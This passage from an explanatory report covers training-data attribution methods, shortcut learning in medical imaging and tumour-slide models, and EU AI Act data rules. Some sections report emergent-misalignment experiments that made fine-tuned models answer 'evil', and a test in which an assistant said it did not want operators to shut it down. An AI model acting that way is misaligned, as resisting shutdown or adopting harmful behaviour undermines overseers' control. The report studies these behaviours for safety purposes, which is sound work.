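A second experiment varied the share of dog images in the training data that had a coloured patch, from none to all. As the share rose, the network misclassified more ships that had the patch as dogs, and more of the highlighted pixels in the training images fell inside the patch. This supports the method, but the researchers examined only five test images at each level. The patch was also visible in those images, so an ordinary saliency map might have revealed it too.

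They also tested whether the highlighted pixels affect learning. For 1,000 pairs of training and test images, they kept 20% of the training image's pixels, replaced the rest with the dataset's average, and trained the network for one more step on the result. The loss on the test image fell by 0.078 on average when they kept the pixels that the map ranked highest, but rose by 0.083 when they kept a random 20%.

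### Tracing an internal direction

All these scores start from a particular test example, and its incidental details can affect the ranking. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, start instead from a direction v in a language model's internal numbers that represents a concept, such as harmful intent. If a(x) is the list of internal numbers that a text x produces at one layer, the strength of the concept is

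f(x) = v · a(x)

The method replaces the gradient of the test loss in the influence formula with the gradient of f. The scores then estimate how each training example affects the strength of the concept rather than the probability of one exact answer.

One example is an answer about revenge that also mentions identity checks and freedom of speech laws. Ordinary influence functions traced it to training data about legal terms, tax relief and restaurants, while Concept Influence traced it to data about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

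To test the rankings, Kowal and colleagues used emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad answers makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. They fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and faulty mathematics. Half of each dataset was harmless. They then removed the highest-ranked examples, repeated the fine-tuning, and had another language model rate the retrained models' answers for "evil" from 0 to 100.

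Removing those examples substantially lowered the rating on every dataset, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions. Training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples could produce a worse model than training on everything. With insecure code, the rating was about 1 for the full set and about ten times as high for a selected subset. Kowal and colleagues conclude that a small fraction of the data can dominate the behaviour. Part of the increase is expected, because a good ranking leaves out the harmless half of the data. The result shows that a few examples can be enough to produce the behaviour, but the rest of the harmful half may still have contributed a lot.

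Concept Influence is as slow as ordinary influence functions, so the researchers derived two faster scores by dropping parts of the formula. The first, projection difference, compares the training answer with the answer the model would have given anyway. The second, the vector filter, uses only the training answer.

| Method | Score for a training example | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
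| Concept Influence | Influence formula with the gradient of f | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection difference | v · a(training answer) − v · a(model's own answer) | 142 seconds |
| Vector filter | v · a(training answer) | 57 seconds |

The vector filter is about 20 times faster than Concept Influence, even without counting the time needed to prepare the inverse Hessian. It also needs no fine-tuned model, so a developer can use it before training. But it measures how strongly an example expresses the concept, not how much the example would teach it. When the harmful examples were faulty mathematics, with no text that looked evil, the filter sometimes failed completely to find them.

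The vector filter did well on OASST1, a public collection of conversations written by people, of which about 2% to 3% are toxic. Fine-tuning on the English conversations raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its "evil" rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that the filter ranked safest gave the same instruction score and an "evil" rating of 0.8. All three ratings are very low on a 100-point scale, so the more notable result is that 5% of the data was enough to reach the same instruction score.

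The methods do not agree closely on which examples matter. On three of the four misalignment datasets, the correlation between Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions was between 0.37 and 0.45. A developer therefore has to decide whether to trace one answer or a general concept before looking for the data responsible.

### Counting the examples behind a feature

Once every example has a score, a developer can summarise how widely a feature's support is spread. As an illustration, for positive scores s₁, s₂ and so on, define

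effective number of examples = (Σ sᵢ)² / Σ sᵢ²

Ten equal scores give an effective number of 10. If one score is 9 and the other nine are 1, the sum is 18 and the sum of squares is 90, so the effective number is 324/90, or 3.6. All ten examples still contribute, but the support is about as concentrated as if it came from three or four examples with equal scores.

A high effective number does not guarantee coverage. The nine copies in the ridge example have an effective number of 9, but they all show the second feature at the same value. Ten photographs of the same cow in the same field would have the same problem. It helps to add up the scores within each source before applying the formula. If ten equal scores come from two farms, five from each, the effective number of farms is 2. The result then depends on having recorded the right sources, as in any coverage audit.

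Harmful examples need separate treatment, because positive and negative scores could cancel in the sum. Any error in the scores also carries over to the formula's result, and influence functions can understate the combined support from many similar examples.

### How broad the support is in language models

Grosse and colleagues were the first to apply influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. In a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of the training sequences they searched accounted for 12% to 52% of the positive influence, depending on the prompt. They conclude that typical answers do not come from memorising a handful of sequences. However, these percentages do not determine how widely the influence is spread. If a million sequences have positive scores and the top 10,000 account for 52% of the total, the effective number of sequences is at most about 37,000.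 It could be far lower, because the scores within the top 1% are also very unequal.

The kind of training text that most influenced an answer changed with the size of the model. In one test, an assistant answered that it did not want its operators to shut it down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training sequences merely shared phrases such as "continue existing". For the largest model, they included a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer wants its crew to stay, and a story about a man close to death in a desert. Larger models also made more use of English text when answering in Korean or Turkish. But even for the largest model, a training sequence had almost no influence if it mentioned the content of the answer before the content of the prompt.

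*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) compared how two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, answered factual questions and simple mathematics problems. It scored 5 million training documents by their influence on the answers. If a document helped a model calculate the slope of one line, it usually helped with other slopes too. For factual questions, however, the models mostly relied on different documents for each question.

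The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For the mathematics problems, the figures were 7.4% and 0%. For problems about slopes, the influential documents often contained the general formula or a program that implements it. Ruis and colleagues infer that the models had learned procedures from many documents rather than looking up answers.

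Ruis and colleagues' two measures of breadth disagree. Relative to the amount of information in the answer, each document had less influence on mathematics than on facts, which suggests broader support. But in the larger model, the top documents held a larger share of the total influence for mathematics than for facts, which suggests narrower support. Ruis and colleagues suggest that this second difference may arise because a model needs to see a fact many times to memorise it, or that it may be noise. A procedure used for many questions can still rest on relatively few documents.

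Both studies searched only part of the training data. Scoring all of it for one question would take about as much computation as training the model, and a sample can miss a rare document that an answer depends on. Both also left out the influence of fine-tuning data, even though a small, skewed collection can teach the model a new shortcut.

*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that scientific and technical text became more important relative to other text later in training. Which data appears influential therefore depends on when researchers take the measurement, and scores from a single point in training can miss data that mattered earlier.

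### Whether high scores find the right examples

The relevance of the top documents is weak evidence that they taught the model anything. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They blamed errors in the approximations, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged, and the method's focus on changes in a model's weights, which need not match changes in its behaviour.

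*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, November 2026) reports a more controlled test. The researchers trained one model on a full dataset and a second on the same data without any sentence they could find that had a given property, such as using a certain point of grammar or stating a certain fact. They kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong. The removed sentences must have mattered for those questions, so the researchers could check whether influence functions ranked those sentences highly. The models were small, with training sets of 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

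The results depended on the property. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten training sentences had the property. The best figure was 51% for words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation, and for the word order of questions. It was 30% for reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", where an ordinary keyword search scored 100%. For facts, it was 35% with a model trained on a mixed collection of texts and 26% with one trained on Wikipedia.

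Many of the apparent misses were related sentences. "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive, but it could still help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". For facts, 66% of the top sentences in the Wikipedia model mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France, and only 19% mentioned both. Sindlinger and colleagues treat most of these sentences as indirect support, which would mean that facts rest on a wider range of text than the sentences that state them. They did not test this by removing the indirect sentences as well.

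Retraining gives some support to that reading. On facts that Wikipedia covered well, the full model answered 20.5% correctly, or about 660. The second model, trained without the sentences that connected the two names, failed on 261 of these, which implies that it still got about 400 right. Some of those may be lucky guesses, since the test was multiple choice, and the filter may have missed sentences that used other names.

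These scores also relied on matched pairs of correct and incorrect sentences, which a developer usually lacks. The researchers ranked training sentences by the difference between their influence on a correct sentence and on a matching wrong one, such as "The boy hurt herself". For reflexives and words like "anymore", the correct sentence alone was not enough to find the right training data.

### Outliers, cost and chance

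Besides favouring shared wording, tracing methods can err by favouring unusual examples. Bacha and George found that influence functions often returned mislabelled or atypical images, and tended to return the same ones for many different test images. Gradient starvation helps to explain this. The loss is about 140 times as steep for an outlier that a network misclassifies with a margin of −3 as for an ordinary example that it classifies correctly with a margin of 5, even if the ordinary example and thousands like it taught the network the feature earlier in training.

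Dividing each score by the length of the example's gradient, as the cosine score does, removes this advantage but can create a different bias. In the factual test by Sindlinger and colleagues, 22% of the top sentences were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers think the division gave too much weight to a single name in a very short text.

The computing required still limits how thoroughly anyone can check these scores. Sindlinger and colleagues used 1,730 hours of computing on graphics processors for their experiments, although their models were tiny by current standards and they trained each one only once.

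Measuring an example's influence from a single training run is a weakness because another run on the same data could produce a different model, a problem called underspecification. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines influence as the change that removing an example makes to the whole distribution of results over many runs. In a small regression task, removing one point changed the average prediction the most, while removing another changed the average only modestly but made the predictions vary far more from run to run. A developer who looked only at averages would have missed the second point's role in keeping predictions consistent between runs.

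This also offers a more favourable explanation for failed tests of influence functions. Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe the test that compares their predictions with the effect of removing one example as "not broken, just noisy". If removing an example shifts a model's output by a hundredth of the standard deviation between runs, it would take about 80,000 runs with the example and 80,000 without it for the shift to be twice its standard error.

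Removing a larger group of examples makes the effect easier to detect and avoids the problem of copies replacing one another. A developer can use the quick-to-compute scores to choose a group, such as all the photographs from one farm, then remove it and retrain with several random seeds. If the model stops relying on the feature, the feature depended on that group. If nothing changes, the other examples were enough to teach it, and removing further groups in turn would show how widely the feature is supported across the training data.

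## Medical systems that relied on the wrong features and the rules on their training data

Hospitals differ in their scanners, their patients and how often they see a given disease. A network that can identify which hospital an image came from can therefore use that information to help predict the diagnosis. Developers often build medical datasets from only a few hospitals, so medicine is a good field for examining whether wider data would have prevented such a shortcut.

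### Pneumonia models that recognised the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Signs of pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and 1.0% from a hospital network in Indiana. The researchers trained one model on Mount Sinai's X-rays, one on the NIH's and one on both, then measured each model's AUC on new X-rays.

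| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | Both pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The AUC is also the chance that a model scores a random image with the disease higher than a random image without it. In the pooled test, nearly three-quarters of such pairs consist of a Mount Sinai X-ray with pneumonia and an NIH X-ray without it. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH X-ray, whatever the images show, gets all those pairs right, and it reached an AUC of 0.861. The network's AUC of 0.931 is therefore weak evidence that it could recognise pneumonia. Within either hospital, where this rule is useless, the network trained on both did about as well as the one trained on that hospital alone.

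Zech and colleagues emphasise that the AUC of the network trained on both hospitals dropped from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana. That was still the highest AUC of the three networks there, so pooling the data may have helped, but Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, too few to be sure. Much of the drop probably occurred because the shortcut had inflated the first figure.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence. The researchers made five datasets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. In every dataset 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases from each hospital varied.

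| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The better the hospital predicted the disease, the better the network did at the two hospitals it had trained on, but it did no better in Indiana. When the disease rates at the two hospitals were equal, the network did about equally well there and in Indiana. The network and the size of the dataset stayed the same throughout, which supports the view that the data determine which features a model uses.

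A separate network trained to identify the hospital was right for over 99.9% of X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Cropping out the token would not have hidden the hospital, though. When the researchers divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were individually enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

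Using a single hospital's data would not have solved the problem either. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error on 6,254 images. The pneumonia rate was 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored one set of images with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

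A coverage audit would have found no gap in the pooled collection, which included 1,353 NIH X-rays with pneumonia and 27,881 Mount Sinai X-rays without it. But the pneumonia rate differed between the hospitals. Some of the difference was real, because most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Labelling also contributed, because Mount Sinai's X-rays counted as positive if a radiologist mentioned pneumonia even as a possibility. G-AUDIT could probably have flagged the hospital as both predictive of pneumonia and detectable from the X-rays. These networks performed a simulated screening task and were not in clinical use.

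### COVID-19 models trained on separate sources

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported networks that could detect the disease accurately in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) noticed that many of these groups had taken their positive images from one source and their negative images from another, so any consistent difference between the sources would match the label perfectly.

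The researchers built a similar dataset from 408 positive X-rays, taken from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. Networks trained on it did very well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. They also trained networks on the Spanish images, expecting fewer shortcuts because the positives and negatives came from the same region. These networks did well on images from their own sources but badly on the first dataset. The Spanish negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, and the positives and negatives dated from different periods.

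In a similar test, *Evaluation of deep learning for COVID‐19 diagnosis* used healthy X-rays from one source for training and another for testing. One network, VGG19, had a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.00, so it identified nearly all the infected patients but also classified the healthy ones as infected. Swapping the two healthy sources gave almost the same result, 0.96 and 0.01. The network had probably learned what healthy X-rays from the training source look like and classified everything else as COVID-19.

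DeGrave and colleagues tested several other explanations for the poor results at new hospitals. Simpler models had the same problem, so the size of the network did not explain it. Performance was also poor when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it. They ran this test because images in scientific papers may show more obvious disease than ordinary hospital X-rays.

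The researchers then looked for the features responsible. Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the left-or-right markers, arrows, image edges and the outline of the heart. They also trained a second kind of network to alter negative X-rays until they resembled positive ones, and vice versa. This network changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but it often added or removed markers and altered the borders too.

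Editing the X-rays confirmed that the networks used two of these cues. Giving a negative X-ray the marker from a positive one raised the predicted log odds of COVID-19 by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700. Each edit was compared with up to 1,000 random patches of the same size and had a much larger effect than nearly all of them. These figures come from individual images, so they don't measure how much the cues mattered on average.

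The training data lacked negative X-rays from the sources that supplied the positive ones, and vice versa. DeGrave and colleagues recommend collecting and processing images the same way as the hospitals that will use the system. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021) describes the study's models as potential tools that could cause diagnostic errors if hospitals deployed them. The cases are therefore evidence about research models and don't show that patients were harmed.

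### Cues that come from medical practice

Testing at a new hospital exposed the COVID-19 models' reliance on shortcuts, but it can miss a shortcut that works in many hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could infer a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals as well as old ones. If infection rates differ between men and women everywhere, a model could use sex as a cue and still pass the test. The researchers infer that only a minority of their models' performance came from genuine signs of disease, but they did not measure how much of the remaining performance depended on such cues.

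Medical treatment can also create a cue that appears in X-rays from every hospital. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest drain. Many X-rays labelled as showing a collapsed lung therefore also show a drain, which is easier to see than the collapse. A model that relies on drains could do well at every hospital and still miss collapsed lungs in new emergency patients, who need the diagnosis most because they haven't been treated yet.

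Some of the cues in photographs of skin lesions have the same origin, such as the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious moles, which would still appear in a wider sample from the same clinics. The coloured patches in Le and colleagues' data are easier to deal with, because a developer can add them to malignant images. Sampling from a wider choice of clinics might weaken the link between image size and malignancy that G-AUDIT found.

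### Tumour slides and correlations in the disease

In some cancer models, the shortcut is part of the disease. Doctors choose some treatments based on biomarkers, measurable properties of a tumour such as a mutation in a particular gene. Laboratories normally find these with molecular tests, but several research groups have trained networks to predict them from stained microscope slides, which would be faster and cheaper.

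In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (*Nature Biomedical Engineering*, 2026), Dawood and colleagues asked whether the accuracy of such networks came from the biomarker each was supposed to detect or from something related to it. They compared several leading deep learning methods, using data from 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer, according to The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026).

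In colorectal cancer, mutations in the gene BRAF often occur together with microsatellite instability (MSI), a build-up of errors in short, repeated stretches of DNA. According to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, a network can learn to use this combination of cues instead of the effects of the BRAF mutation itself, so its predictions become unreliable when the mutation and MSI don't occur together.

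To see how this could go unnoticed, suppose a hospital has 1,000 colorectal tumours. Of the 200 with MSI, 100 have a BRAF mutation, compared with 40 of the 800 without MSI. A network that detects MSI perfectly and predicts BRAF mutations from MSI alone would have an AUC of 0.80 over all 1,000 tumours, but only 0.50, the same as guessing, within each group. If the hospital relied on MSI to identify the mutation, it would wrongly identify 100 patients as having it and miss 40 who did.

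Dawood and colleagues looked for this pattern by testing networks within subgroups, such as only high-grade breast cancers (those whose cells a pathologist rated as very abnormal) or only tumours with MSI. Accuracy often dropped substantially. The same happened to networks that predicted MSI when the researchers divided the patients by other molecular features, tumour grade or total number of mutations. The ASCO Post's *Research Suggests AI Pathology Models May Take Unreliable 'Shortcuts'* adds that they used permutation tests, which compare a result with results from shuffled data.

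The drops are good evidence of shortcuts, but a subgroup test compares different tumours. A counterfactual test would require removing MSI from a tumour and leaving everything else unchanged, which nobody can do. A BRAF mutation might be harder to see in some kinds of tumour, and then even a network that relied only on the mutation's effects would do worse on them. Small subgroups also give less certain results.

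A simpler check compared the networks with predictions based only on the tumour's grade, which pathologists already record. For some biomarkers, the networks were right just over 80% of the time, and the grade-based predictions were right about 75% of the time. A network could therefore get most of its score just by recognising grade, and the other five points or so might come from the biomarker or from another related feature. Like the text-only model that beat radiologists on questions about missing X-rays, this result shows why a high score needs to be compared with a simple baseline.

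### Why a representative sample would not have helped

The link between BRAF and MSI is biological, so even a perfectly representative sample of patients would contain it. Doubling the number of hospitals would mostly add more tumours in which the two occur together. In the COVID-19 collections, by contrast, the link between marker and disease came from how researchers had assembled the images.

Whether MSI counts as a spurious feature depends on the definition a developer uses. If a feature is spurious only when its link with the label fails in use, MSI may not qualify, because the link persists in most hospitals. Under Steinmann and colleagues' definition, MSI is spurious because it is not what a doctor who orders a BRAF test wants to know. Dawood and colleagues warn that confusing MSI with a BRAF mutation would lead doctors to choose the wrong treatment.

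This explains how earlier studies could report good results. *Generalizable biomarker prediction from cancer pathology slides with self-supervised deep learning* tested six types of network on a large set of patients outside the training data. It rated the predictions of MSI and BRAF as good enough for clinical use, but not those of PIK3CA, KRAS and NRAS. The outside patients presumably had the same link between BRAF and MSI, so a network that used the link would still have predicted BRAF well. This shortcut could explain why BRAF was the only mutation the networks predicted well, although BRAF mutations may also have clearer effects on tissue.

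Researchers have not settled the disagreement. A review, *Next-Generation Biomarkers and Artificial Intelligence in Colorectal Cancer*, still describes both predictions as clinical-grade. For MSI, it cites a pooled analysis of 30 studies with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.86. Those are overall figures, so they don't show how the networks perform on tumours where MSI occurs without the characteristics that usually accompany it.

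Better coverage of combinations of features could help where a representative sample does not. In the example with 1,000 tumours, a developer could keep 40 tumours with each combination of BRAF and MSI, and MSI would then carry no information about BRAF. But this would leave only 160 tumours, and the developer would still have to balance grade and other mutations. Some mutations also almost never occur together, so no collection would have many tumours with both, and the developer couldn't remove the correlation between them by choosing patients.

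The University of Warwick announcement says these tools are useful for research and for deciding which patients to test first, but not as replacements for molecular tests. None of the X-ray or slide studies measured how often shortcuts affect decisions in systems that hospitals already use. They tested research models, often because the researchers suspected a problem, so their results don't show how common shortcuts are in general.

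### What Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates the data used to build high-risk AI systems, which include most AI-enabled medical devices. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, only a narrow group may fall outside this class, such as some low-risk devices that makers can certify themselves.

The main rules on data are in Article 10, whose text as amended in July 2026 appears in the European Commission's *Article 10*. The rules require training, validation and test data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. The data must also have suitable statistical properties, including for the groups of people on whom the system will be used, and must take account of the place and setting of use.

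This is closest to a requirement for representative data, although the article sets no numerical standard. It also partly requires coverage, because developers must identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance and work out how to address them. But it doesn't specify a minimum number of examples for each group or mention rare combinations of features. A developer could pass separate checks of hospitals and diagnoses without noticing that one hospital supplied nearly all the positive cases.

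Article 10 covers datasets and how developers manage them, but does not require proof of which features the trained model relies on. The nearest requirement is that developers examine their data for biases likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, and take suitable measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. A regulator could reasonably read this as covering a BRAF shortcut that leads to the wrong treatment. However, the article doesn't specify subgroup tests, edits or comparisons with a simple baseline, the checks that exposed the faults in these medical models.

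The rules would probably catch some of the problems in these medical systems more easily than others. Developers must have suitable practices for recording where their data came from, which should expose a COVID-19 collection with a different source for each label. DeGrave and colleagues also call for routine reporting of such details. But Article 10 allows a combination of datasets to meet the standard even if the individual datasets do not. This makes sense when one dataset fills another's gaps, but combining sources also created the shortcuts in the chest X-rays. In the tumour slides, by contrast, the misleading correlation occurs naturally, so a collection could meet the standard for representativeness because it includes that correlation in its natural proportions.

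### When the rules apply

Article 10 does not yet apply to medical devices. In July 2026, the EU postponed the requirements for high-risk systems through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were late, which made the rules more burdensome than expected.

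According to the law firm Cobalt, the requirements for standalone high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into regulated products, they apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter*, published by an industry association that had asked for a delay, confirms that the 2028 date covers medical technologies.

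Medical devices may still end up under different rules. During the negotiations, industry groups wanted the AI requirements to apply to medical devices only through the EU's existing device laws. The European Parliament proposed a version of this, but the final agreement left it out. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* describes a separate European Commission proposal to change the device laws, which would have a similar effect. If it passes, Article 10 would no longer apply directly to these devices. Under the amending regulation, the laws for products in that category are expected to adopt corresponding requirements eventually, so rules on training data could return in another form.

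The Digital Omnibus also made it easier to test for some shortcuts. To check a model within ethnic groups, for example, a developer needs to know each patient's ethnicity, but EU law restricts the use of such sensitive data. The AI Act already let developers of high-risk systems use this data to detect and correct bias when strictly necessary. The European Union extended this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to the developers and users of other AI systems. It also intended the permission to take effect before the high-risk requirements apply, so that developers can begin this work early.
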